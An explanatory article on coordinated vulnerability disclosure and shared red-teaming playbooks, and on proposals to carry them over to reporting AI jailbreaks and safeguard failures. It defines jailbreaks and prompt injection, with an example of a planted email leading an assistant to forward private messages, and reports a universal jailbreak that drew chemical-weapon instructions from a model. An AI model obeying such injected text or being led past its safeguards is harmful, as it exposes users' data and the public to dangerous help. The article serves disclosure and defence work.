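# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and shared red-teaming playbooks as a model for AI safety testing

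## How software flaws are reported and cyberattacks rehearsed

Security flaws that outsiders find in software are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it once a fix exists or an agreed delay has passed. A second practice, the joint exercise, prepares defenders for real attacks. A red team attacks a system as an adversary would, a team of defenders, sometimes from an allied country, responds, and the two teams then discuss what they learned. The written result is a playbook, a set of attack methods or response steps that others can reuse. Since about 2023, officials, researchers and AI developers have proposed both practices as a model for testing AI systems.

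*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which produced the guide, has passed flaw reports between finders and software makers since 1988. It reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: "What should I do with this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to have it, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

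### From private report to publication

In late 2025, a flaw in React went through the whole sequence in four days. React is a free toolkit for building websites, and part of it can run on a website's server. On 29 November, security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported through the bug bounty of Meta, the company that created React, that this part mishandled incoming data. An attacker without an account could send a specially built request and make the server run the attacker's code.

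The next day Meta's security staff confirmed the flaw. In this step, called triage, the vendor (the maker of the product) checks whether a report is correct and new, and decides how urgent it is. Triage takes up much of the work in any CVD operation because many reports are vague, mistaken or already known. The number of reports has grown now that AI models find bugs by the thousand. Risky Bulletin reported that a single Anthropic project found more than 23,000 in six weeks.

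By 1 December the React team had a fix. Before releasing it, the team brought in hosting companies and the open-source projects that build on React to check the fix and set up temporary protections for their customers. It released the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December. In the announcement, React (2025), the team told users to upgrade immediately and said it would give further technical details once the fix had reached everyone. It identified the flaw as CVE-2025-55182 and rated its severity 10.0.

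The number comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. CERT-EU's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), which warned the EU's institutions the next day, carried the same number, so an administrator who read both notices could tell that they concerned the same flaw and the same fix. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and many of them are software makers that number the flaws in their own products.

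The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the attack can come over a network, whether the attacker needs a login or a victim who clicks on something, and how much the attack would damage the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. A published formula turns the answers into a number. The React flaw scored 10.0 because a remote attacker could take over the server without an account or a victim's help. The score describes the flaw but is a poor guide to any one user's exposure, since a website that did not use React on a server was not at risk from this flaw. Vendors and administrators therefore still have to decide what to repair first.

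Publication informs attackers as well as defenders. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025), who found the flaw, reports that a working demonstration of the attack began to circulate about 30 hours after the announcement and that he released his own some hours later. Anyone who had not upgraded by then was in real danger. CERT/CC therefore lists deployment, when users install the fix, as a separate phase after publication.

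### How long a flaw stays secret

The embargo is the time between the private report of a flaw and its publication. React's lasted four days, but most vendors need more time, and the best-known limit is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, applies this limit to nearly all its reports. Under the rules in Google Project Zero (2019), which the team has since revised, if the vendor ships a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a flaw fixed on day 50 is published on day 80. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor commits to delivering one within another 14 days. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days.

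Vendors mostly meet the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within the extension. The team published the other 60 with no patch available. It has granted longer exceptions in only ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that stayed under embargo for 216 days. These figures may overstate how well coordinated disclosure works overall, because Project Zero is backed by Google and the team understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over others that come without a deadline.

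Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by pointing out that attackers often find the same flaws independently, so silence protects users less than it seems to. The team adds that its reports usually describe one step in a longer attack, and that anyone able to supply the missing steps could probably have managed without the report. On this view, publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm, and the threat of publication makes every vendor work faster. The argument is weaker for flaws that are easy to exploit. Project Zero concedes that some attackers wait for these, and the React case shows that the wait can be as short as 30 hours even when a fix is available.

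In July 2025 the team began experimenting with public notices at the start of the embargo (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor and the product and gives the date the 90 days expire, but keeps the technical details private. The team hopes that companies that build on the product will hear early that a fix is coming and ask for it.

### The quarrel that produced the custom

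Deadlines of this kind are a compromise between researchers and vendors, giving the vendor time to fix a flaw but limiting how long the researcher must wait to publish. In the 1990s many researchers published flaws as soon as they found them, often on public mailing lists and sometimes with a working exploit, a program that carries out the attack. They did so because a vendor could ignore a private report without consequence. CERT/CC (2000) described researchers and administrators who felt they had no choice but to go public "in an attempt to coerce the vendors into addressing the problem". Vendors complained that publishing flaws this way helped criminals, and some tried to suppress it. In 2005 Cisco, the maker of network equipment, went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from spreading details of a weakness in its routers that he had just presented at a conference. Private reporting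 with no time limit did not work well either. Google's researchers had used it for more than a decade before Project Zero, letting the vendor choose the publication date; many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero reserves the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" (CVD) for that older arrangement, but the term is now commonly used more broadly to include embargoes with a fixed end.

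CERT/CC had a large part in developing coordinated disclosure. In early November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through much of the early internet, and the people who fought it had no agreed way to reach one another. Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to 14 November, within two weeks of the outbreak. Its sponsor, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reasoned that there were too many kinds of computers and networks for any single organisation to keep enough expertise in house. The new centre would put experts in touch with affected users and authorities, and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities (DARPA, 1988).

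In October 2000, CERT/CC committed to publishing every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. It could publish sooner if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard. It would not distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harmed many more people than they helped. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, but the centre reserves the right to decline a case or leave it unpublished.

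A coordinator is useful when one flaw affects many products. A finder who wants to warn thirty companies has to reach the right person in each, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) lists reliable contact details and delivery at scale among the main difficulties for academic researchers. CERT/CC takes over this work. It checks the report, decides whether to accept the case, contacts the vendors, and sets an embargo with them and the finder. It also alerts downstream vendors, whose products contain the faulty component. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC normally shows the vendor and the finder a draft of its public notice. By submitting the report, the finder accepts CERT/CC's authority over how the case is handled, but can still publish alone at any time.

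In 2025 three researchers at Tel Aviv University found a flaw, named MadeYouReset, in many programs that use HTTP/2, one of the standard protocols for delivering web pages. An attacker could make a server cancel requests but keep processing them, until it had no capacity left for other users. The internet company Cloudflare learned of the flaw in May through coordinated disclosure and found its own systems safe (Forster, Kennedy and colleagues, *MadeYouReset*, 2025). Fastly, a competitor, had a fix running by 2 June. The flaw became public on 13 August, well after the usual 45-day embargo would have ended. Varnish Software patched its enterprise product on 19 June but its open-source edition only on the day of publication. A likely reason is that anyone can read an open-source patch and work out the flaw from it, which is why Project Zero treats such a patch as roughly equal to publication.

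The vendors disagreed about what the report described. In replies printed beneath CERT/CC's notice, the developers of Node.js, a common server program, did not consider it a vulnerability, and the working group responsible for the HTTP standard objected to any suggestion that the protocol was at fault and blamed individual implementations. Others, such as the makers of the Envoy server, had already closed the hole by accident when they defended against a similar attack in 2023. CERT/CC published the objections alongside its own assessment, as its policy requires. This practice lets a coordinator spread a warning without first getting everyone to accept it.

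Organizations disagree about how widely to share a vulnerability report before publication. CERT/CC shares reports with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be safe. Project Zero by default shares them only with the responsible vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about who is included. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, also warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Any plan to pass attack methods quickly among many AI developers and governments faces the same difficulty.

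### Disclosure programmes, bug bounties and safe harbor

A finder who goes straight to the vendor can use its disclosure programme, a published channel for receiving flaw reports. The programme states which systems outsiders may test, how they may test them, and what will happen to a report. CISA and its partners advise vendors to keep the scope wide, since attackers won't keep to a narrow one, but to forbid testers from planting malware, copying or deleting data, or knocking a service offline. Testers should do only what is needed to confirm that a flaw exists. The vendor should reply within a set time, for example two to three business days, and keep the channel separate from ordinary customer support, where reports tend to get lost. A US directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on suppliers that operate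 in the Union.

Unlike an ordinary disclosure programme, a bug bounty pays for valid reports, as Meta's does. Payment attracts testers, but some bounty schemes make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, which can stop them from ever publishing their findings. The agencies advise vendors to avoid blanket agreements of this sort and to check that any outside firm running a bounty for them avoids them too.

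Safe harbor is an organisation's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within the stated rules. Either kind of programme may include it or leave it out. Researchers need it because anti-hacking laws, in the United States chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depend on whether the owner authorised the access, and well-meaning testers use much the same techniques as malicious attackers. The agencies' sample text has the vendor declare the research authorised and promise that it "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". If a third party sues, the vendor promises only to make its authorisation known, and the researcher must still defend the case.

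### Attack exercises between allies

CVD deals with flaws one at a time, as they turn up, while an exercise tests how well an organisation would withstand and recover from a whole attack. The cheapest form is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a simulated incident without touching live systems. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors use it to test their own disclosure programmes. In more demanding exercises, a red team mounts simulated attacks and a blue team tries to detect and stop them.

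Taiwan's Cyber Offensive and Defensive Exercise (CODE) is one of the demanding exercises. The government has held it every two years since 2013, and *Cyber Security Exercises and Audits*, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes it as an extended engagement with experts from domestic and foreign agencies. Foreign teams first took part in 2019, when the United States became co-host. Defense News correspondent Yeo listed red teams from Australia, the Czech Republic, Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia alongside those of the two hosts, with six more countries observing.

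The 2019 programme lasted five days, including three days of simulation. Red teams of foreign and Taiwanese specialists imitated a North Korean operation by attacking the websites of Taiwanese government bodies and financial institutions, while a blue team of Taiwanese experts defended them. Afterwards the participants exchanged reports in a confidential meeting. Taiwanese officials counted some 30 million attacks a month from abroad on government networks. Foreign red teams are likely to appeal to Taiwan because they bring habits and tools that local defenders have not met.

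Because the meeting is closed, participants can speak frankly about weaknesses they would never admit in public, and allies learn of a method before criminals do. But outsiders cannot tell which attacks succeeded or whether anyone fixed the flaws. The public has to rely largely on the word of officials, such as the unnamed one who told the Taipei Times that the drills had given Taiwanese experts a valuable opportunity to work with foreign professionals.

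Cyber Storm, which CISA runs every two years, is much bigger than CODE and mainly trains people to tell one another what is happening during an attack. Its ninth edition, in 2024, simulated major attacks on critical infrastructure. It had 2,200 participants from 11 countries, and Taiwan joined for the first time, remotely. According to the Taipei Times, the exercise examined the roles of government agencies and civil society groups and the flow of intelligence between countries. The Taiwanese participants analysed the simulated incidents and sent out warnings through their national information-sharing centres. Sharing attack methods requires this kind of communication as well as the skills in attack and defence that CODE teaches, since a red team's discovery is of little use to allies who don't hear about it.

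### What a shared playbook contains

Reports from an exercise help others only if everyone uses the same terms in the same way. One team's "credential theft" may be another's "account compromise", so a defender with forty reports in several languages cannot easily tell how many different methods they describe. Security teams have dealt with this mainly by using a common catalogue and file format.

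MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques based on observations of real attacks. It groups the techniques by purpose, or "tactic", such as getting into a network, staying there unnoticed or carrying off data, and gives each technique its own number. Phishing, for instance, is a technique for getting in, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving attackers access. Each entry describes the technique in general terms, names groups known to have used it, and suggests ways to detect and hinder it. If a red team writes its report as a list of ATT&CK numbers, defenders elsewhere can check whether they would have noticed each technique.

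The file format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). Unlike an ATT&CK entry, which describes a general method, a STIX record can describe a particular case in machine-readable form. It consists of small objects and the links between them. Suppose a bank receives a malicious attachment. Its analysts create one object for the file's digital fingerprint, another for the phishing technique with its ATT&CK number, and a link recording that the fingerprint indicates the technique. They may add an object for the suspected group and one for a recommended response. Another bank's security software can load the record and start blocking the same file within minutes. Records can also carry a marking that specifies how widely recipients may share them, from named individuals only to anyone at all.

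A playbook in the practical sense combines these pieces. It lists the techniques to expect, the signs of each, the steps to take, and who has to take them. The contents may still be wrong or ignored, and a fingerprint stops working as soon as the attacker alters the file. Descriptions of techniques stay useful for longer, because it is harder for an attacker to change a whole way of working than to change one file.

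### Terms for attacks on AI systems

AI developers have borrowed the term "red teaming" for attempts to make their systems misbehave, but much of what their red teams look for has no counterpart in the React case. These teams usually test safeguards, which are measures intended to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a separate filter that blocks suspicious questions and answers.

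A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model past its safeguards, for example by disguising a forbidden request as something harmless. Many jailbreaks work for only one question or topic, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so its user doesn't have to find a new trick each time.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user. Prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might follow instructions in a planted email and forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

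## Proposals to carry these practices over to AI

In 2023 AI developers had no established way to warn one another of a jailbreak, even though a method that bypassed one company's safeguards could also bypass another's. Officials and researchers have since made at least six proposals to address this. All borrow from coordinated disclosure, but they differ on who should judge a report and how much of it the public should eventually see.

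### Developers testing one another

In *Meeting with OpenAI*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then digital minister and chair of the country's National Institute of Cyber Security, argues for a "cybersecurity mentality" towards AI instead of a non-proliferation one. Nuclear non-proliferation, as she described it, lets anyone take part below a certain concentration of uranium and essentially nobody above it. People in cybersecurity assume that every system has flaws and that attackers will get in, so they keep looking for flaws through bug bounties, drills and responsible disclosure, and leave a safety margin. archive.tw, a transcript site that Tang helps to maintain, dates the meeting to 10 October 2023.

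A few months earlier, Tang had suggested a simpler idea to Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two American critics of the technology industry. She proposed ranking AI companies by how long they took to mitigate a harm after it was discovered. She said bug bounties soon show which companies treat outside hackers in good faith, and that a public scoreboard could do the same for AI. Harris asked how this would work when there was a "literally infinite" set of jailbreaks to find. Tang compared them to the mutations of a virus, which Taiwan had tracked during the pandemic through a telephone hotline and daily briefings. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin* is undated, but the speakers discuss the release of Meta's Llama 2 model in July 2023 and an upcoming workshop on 19 August.

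Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023) that Tang called for a "safety race" between developers to replace the race for performance at a Washington summit on 21 September, and discussed cooperation on AI evaluation with Nick Clegg of Meta on the same trip. In the ministry's *Interview with National Review*, apparently from the same month, she explained that developers would share threat assessments and their latest red-teaming results, much as emergency response teams share software vulnerabilities. Tang said the companies had reacted quite positively. Hers is the only account of those talks, and she did not mention any firm commitment.

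Tang wanted an intermediary because competitors will hesitate to tell one another about their weaknesses. She asked OpenAI whether one or more neutral bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could act as "a trusted hub like the CVE". Developers would send incoming vulnerabilities to the hub without revealing trade secrets. A hub that carried confidential reports between companies would work more like CERT/CC than CVE.

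Tang also wanted developers to look for flaws in each other's models. She told the computer scientist Mario Fritz that, unlike security teams, leading developers had no culture of finding one another's vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly. Fritz described existing red teaming as closed and paid for by the developer, which Tang likened to keeping penetration testers on retainer. Fritz added that attacks developed on openly available models had also worked on others, so a weakness found in one company's model may be present in other companies' models. *Conversation with Mario Fritz*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, probably dates from 31 October 2023, since Fritz mentions a US executive order on AI signed the day before.

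Tang gave visiting Harvard students the fullest version of the plan, recorded in the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript *Conversation with Harvard Kennedy School Student Association*. She says every model should undergo independent red teaming before its public release, whether users will reach it through a company's servers or download it. Other leading developers would do the testing, with Taiwan's new AI Evaluation Center, NIST and the UK's AI Safety Institute as go-betweens. The governments would then share playbooks across borders, as she said "15 or more countries" already did through Taiwan's CODE exercises. The transcript is undated, but Tang mentions an upcoming January election and models based on Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023.

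According to the transcript, the countries would probably begin by "applying the meter attack, the sticks and so on to information manipulation attacks". "Meter attack" and "sticks" are very likely automatic transcription errors for MITRE ATT&CK (the technique catalogue) and STIX (the file format), since the same transcript has "the police algorithm" for the opinion tool Polis. If this reading is right, Tang planned to describe propaganda campaigns in the formats that Taiwan and its partners already used for cyberattacks. She planned to extend the arrangement later to biological and other hazards.

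In an undated speech on archive.tw, Tang proposes that the general public also test AI systems by looking for new ways to abuse them, as in a bug bounty, so that society can judge the risks for itself.

In *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang backs an idea of Anthropic's that she calls "buffering". If testers find that a model has even a fraction of a dangerous ability, say a sixth, they should allow that malicious users may be able to supply the rest. She advises against releasing such a model at once, and does not take a cybersecurity mentality to mean releasing first and repairing later. She especially advises against publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they are hard to withdraw, whereas a software maker can at least offer its users a patch.

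Tang did not set a deadline for fixes or a rule for publication. Her plan also depends on companies giving their closest rivals access to unreleased products, which they seem to have little reason to do unless governments or customers insist.

### Protection for independent testers

Companies and government institutes can negotiate permission to test a model, but independent researchers usually cannot. Testing a safeguard requires asking the model for harmful material, which the developer's terms of use tend to forbid. The developer may respond by closing the researcher's account or threatening to sue.

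*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that major AI developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, as long as the researcher followed accepted disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account from suspension. The technical safe harbor is harder to provide because a tester's prompts look much like a criminal's. The paper suggests that developers let independent institutions, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and that they give suspended users a transparent way to appeal.

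Unlike the usual safe harbor in software, the proposed safe harbor would also cover research into what a model says, including bias and harmful advice, even when the research doesn't involve breaking into a system. The proposal addresses the freedom to test, but not where a finder should send a report or when they may publish it.

More than two years later, the protection was still uncertain. Probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security channels, so any safe harbor attached to those channels may not apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, list this as one reason researchers may keep their findings to themselves.

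### What counts as a flaw

A disclosure system needs a rule for what people may report. In software the rule is fairly narrow, because CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability requires the violation of a security policy. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to women than to men violates no security policy, but its developer would presumably want to know about the problem.

For this reason, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) replaces "vulnerability" with the wider term "flaw", meaning behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has documented in an extended model card. An ordinary model card is a short public description of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. The extended card would define the model's purpose and limits precisely enough for an outsider to show that the model had departed from them.

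A reporter would submit evidence of such a departure, and an automated process would check it against the model. This check matters more than it would for most software because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer may be a fluke. If the developer rejected the report, an independent panel would decide the dispute. If a report exposed a problem outside the card's scope, the developer could amend the card to cover it. The three researchers planned a trial, which took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024.

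The weak point is that the developer writes the card. A company can limit what counts as a violation by promising little, and the panel would have to decide whether a vague sentence about "safe use" covered a given case. A larger group that included Ghosh later chose a different test in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which adapted CERT's definition of a vulnerability and extended it beyond security to safety and other undesirable effects. Because the definition includes implicit policies, a developer could not exclude a harm simply by leaving it out of the documentation. But people can keep disagreeing about what an implicit policy requires, and a programme with such a wide scope will attract more reports that engineers cannot act on.

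Several companies prefer a much narrower scope. Google has kept jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it sends users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's argument is stronger for a diffuse fault such as political bias than for a specific jailbreak that a developer can reproduce and train a filter against. The argument also concerns how long a repair takes, and a company can acknowledge a report and pass it to the right team without promising a quick fix.

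Raskin raised the opposite worry in his conversation with Tang. Leaderboards suit acute harms that people can trace to a cause, he said, so companies under pressure from them would produce chronic, diffuse harms that nobody could trace. He and Harris gave the example of industrial chemicals that build up unnoticed in people's bodies. In the transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang responded by proposing to leave familiar dangers to the institutions that already deal with them, such as election and financial authorities, and to use public consultation to find harms that no institution handles. Even a broad definition of "flaw" doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to notice the harm and report it, and people are unlikely to do so for an effect that builds up over years across millions of conversations.

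### A standard report and a coordination centre

In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, lawyers and software security specialists, published a proposal that covers the whole process of reporting a flaw. It begins with a standard form on which researchers would identify the system and its version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which policy the behaviour violated. The developer could then sort reports quickly, and other developers could check whether their own models had the same flaw. Researchers would also follow common rules of engagement, such as avoiding harm to real users during testing.

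Each developer would then run a flaw disclosure programme with a broad scope and a legal safe harbor. This part of the proposal repeats the 2024 demand and adds a place to send reports.

The group's most ambitious idea was a coordination centre for flaws that affect several companies. Jailbreaks often transfer from one developer's model to another's, and a single model may underlie hundreds of products made by other firms. Like CERT/CC, the centre would send reports to the affected parties and help them agree on when to publish. It would also have to handle flaws outside a computer security team's usual expertise, such as discrimination or dangerous biological advice.

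### Programmes for safeguard bypasses

In September 2025 two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which discussed programmes, with or without bounties, for reporting ways around an AI system's safeguards. They welcomed such programmes as a way to keep improving safeguards after a model's release and to build a habit of responsible disclosure.

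Their principles follow ordinary security practice. A developer should define the scope clearly so that participants know what counts as a successful bypass. It should finish internal reviews before inviting outsiders and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies also warned that a bounty cannot replace sound security. A company that opens a programme too early may pay outsiders to find faults it could have found itself, and lack the staff to handle the reports.

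This proposal is the most cautious and the easiest for a company to adopt alone. It leaves the developer whose safeguards have failed in control of each programme, which works well as long as the developer wants to learn about the failures.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that developers always do. Both have experience as testers. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in models from several companies. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit whose red team tests models for developers before release and for governments afterwards. Their complaint partly reflects a wish to have their own reports taken seriously, but the incentives they describe would affect any developer.

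Companies advertise that their models have withstood outside red teams, so admitting that someone has found a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that the reporter cannot see. Fear of liability may also discourage them from acknowledging reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain this, but a shortage of staff would explain it equally well.

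The two authors called on developers to make four changes at once. The most important concerns the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that researchers sign to join a bounty program. The NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.

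Developers should publish the rubric they use to grade severity, in enough detail that a biosecurity expert, for example, could tell whether a submission meets it. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the case would appear in published statistics. This would discourage companies from systematically underrating reports.

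Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Some bounties last only a month or two and target a single type of attack. Finally, developers should regularly exchange jailbreak data and defences, as carmakers share crash data from autonomous vehicles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already has an information-sharing agreement with members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

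In the medium term they would transfer much of this work to an independent clearinghouse with four functions:

- It would accept reports about released models from users and researchers throughout the year, after checking the submitters' identities and binding them to an NDA of the limited kind described above.
- It would grade each report on a common scale drawn up with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether a dangerous-looking answer was really dangerous.
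- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix, and help the developers share defences.
- After the embargo it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and the time each model's developer took to fix them.

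The last function is a more precise version of Tang's scoreboard. Besides being fair, the payments matter because someone who cannot get a proper reward from a developer may sell the jailbreak to criminals. Others may publish what they found out of frustration, as some software researchers did in the 1990s.

The plan depends awkwardly on the companies it would expose. They would pay the bounties and help write the grading scale, but they would also have to accept an outside record of their failures, and fear of such records supposedly keeps them silent now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect legal and regulatory pressure to push them to take part. They point to FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds AI reports into CERT/CC's process, as an early step, and suggest that a clearinghouse could eventually give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines for fixes.

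The identity check and NDA also depart from CERT/CC's practice, which leaves finders free to publish on their own. The clearinghouse would keep the exact prompts secret even after the embargo, presumably because they might still work on an older model or with small changes. This would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the grade was right or the fix had worked, so they would have to trust the clearinghouse and its specialists.

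### One jailbreak, three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on chatbots from three companies, A, B and C. Company A considers it serious and can block it within two weeks. B thinks the answers it produces contain nothing that can't be found in a library. C has never accepted reports of jailbreaks.

Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the researcher would compare the behaviour with each company's extended model card. According to A's card, the model should refuse these requests, so the automated check confirms the flaw and A starts work. B disputes the report, and the independent panel has to decide whether the answers violate B's card. If C's card doesn't mention jailbreaks, the researcher must first persuade C to widen its scope. Because each model is judged against its own documentation, the same jailbreak could count as a flaw at A and as acceptable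 behaviour at B. Unless someone coordinated the three cases, A might publish while C's users were still exposed, and a reader could try the method on C.

With the coordination centre that Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed in 2025, the researcher would fill in one standard report listing all three systems. The centre would send it to the three companies and to other affected firms, including those that had built products on the models. B and C could no longer claim ignorance, and a shared timetable would reduce the danger from A's early fix. But the centre would mainly deliver reports and coordinate responses, so B would still judge the severity itself and could decide not to act.

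The clearinghouse would remove B's control over the grade. Specialists would examine the answers once and assign a severity on the common scale, and the clearinghouse would send the result to all three companies and the relevant government bodies on the same day. A could share examples of the attack with B and C to help them train their filters. When the embargo ended, the researcher could describe the method in general terms, without the prompts, and be paid from the joint fund. B might still refuse to act, since the clearinghouse could not force a repair. Customers and regulators could then see from the clearinghouse's published time-to-fix figures that A had dealt with a serious jailbreak in two weeks and that B had left it open.

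## How AI safeguard failures differ from software bugs

All of these proposals assume that a jailbreak is enough like a software bug for the same routine to work on both. The React flaw suited the routine well because engineers could correct the coding mistake that caused it, an attack that worked on one unpatched server would work on the next, and nobody disputed that a website should not run a stranger's program. Jailbreaks may differ on all three points.

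### Whether a fix exists

Research from before ChatGPT gives some support to Google's view that jailbreaks take too long to fix for a disclosure programme. In *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) point out that a programmer can often fix an ordinary vulnerability with a small, local change. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct.

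The main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. An attacker can make one mislabel a picture by adding a subtle pattern of noise. In a competition to fix this weakness, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. The attack still worked more than half the time. A defence can also create a new weakness, since one that stops attackers from hiding a tank from the classifier may make it easier for them to get it to detect a tank that isn't there.

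Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. This is plausible because a developer can block them without changing the model. The developer can collect a handful of prompts that use the method, generate many variations on them, and train a separate filter to recognise the class. The filter then checks each request before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user.

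A filter can be added quickly, but it leaves the underlying weakness in place. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Blocking one jailbreak in such a model achieves little unless the filter also catches similar ones. A filter broad enough to do that will probably also reject some harmless questions, such as a nurse's question about a toxic dose, much as the more robust image classifier lost accuracy on ordinary pictures.

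Software flaws do not always have clean fixes either. Fixes for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown took a long time and made computers slower, yet the industry handled both flaws under embargo. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want disclosures to put more emphasis on mitigations, which reduce the danger without removing the flaw. The analogy with software still holds here, provided that nobody expects a filter to fix a jailbreak as permanently as a patch fixes a bug.

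### Reproducing a failure that happens one time in ten

Triaging a bug report usually starts with reproducing the bug. Reproducing a safeguard failure in a language model may take many attempts, because the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then a harmful answer.

Suppose a bypass works once in ten tries on average, and each try is independent of the others. All ten of a developer's attempts will fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The developer will therefore see the bypass at least once with probability

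1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

A developer who always stopped after ten attempts would dismiss about a third of genuine reports of this kind. It takes 29 attempts to bring that share below 5 percent.

Checking a fix is harder. If the developer retests n times and sees no failure, the bypass may still work at some lower rate, p. The usual upper limit is the rate at which n clean tries in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

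(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Thirty clean tries therefore still allow a bypass rate of about 10 percent, the rate before the fix, so they are barely enough to show that the fix did anything. The developer would need about 300 clean tries to lower that limit to 1 percent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent. An attacker using a bypass that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and one may be enough if the attacker is seeking weapon instructions.

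With these numbers, testing takes more work but is still possible. Software also has intermittent bugs, such as those that appear only when two processes run in a certain order, and engineers find them by repeating the same test. An AI developer can send 3,000 prompts automatically, but a person or another program then has to judge the answers. Reports would be easier to check if the finder gave the number of successes and attempts, along with the model's version and settings. The automated check that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed would need a threshold for the number of successes in a given number of attempts.

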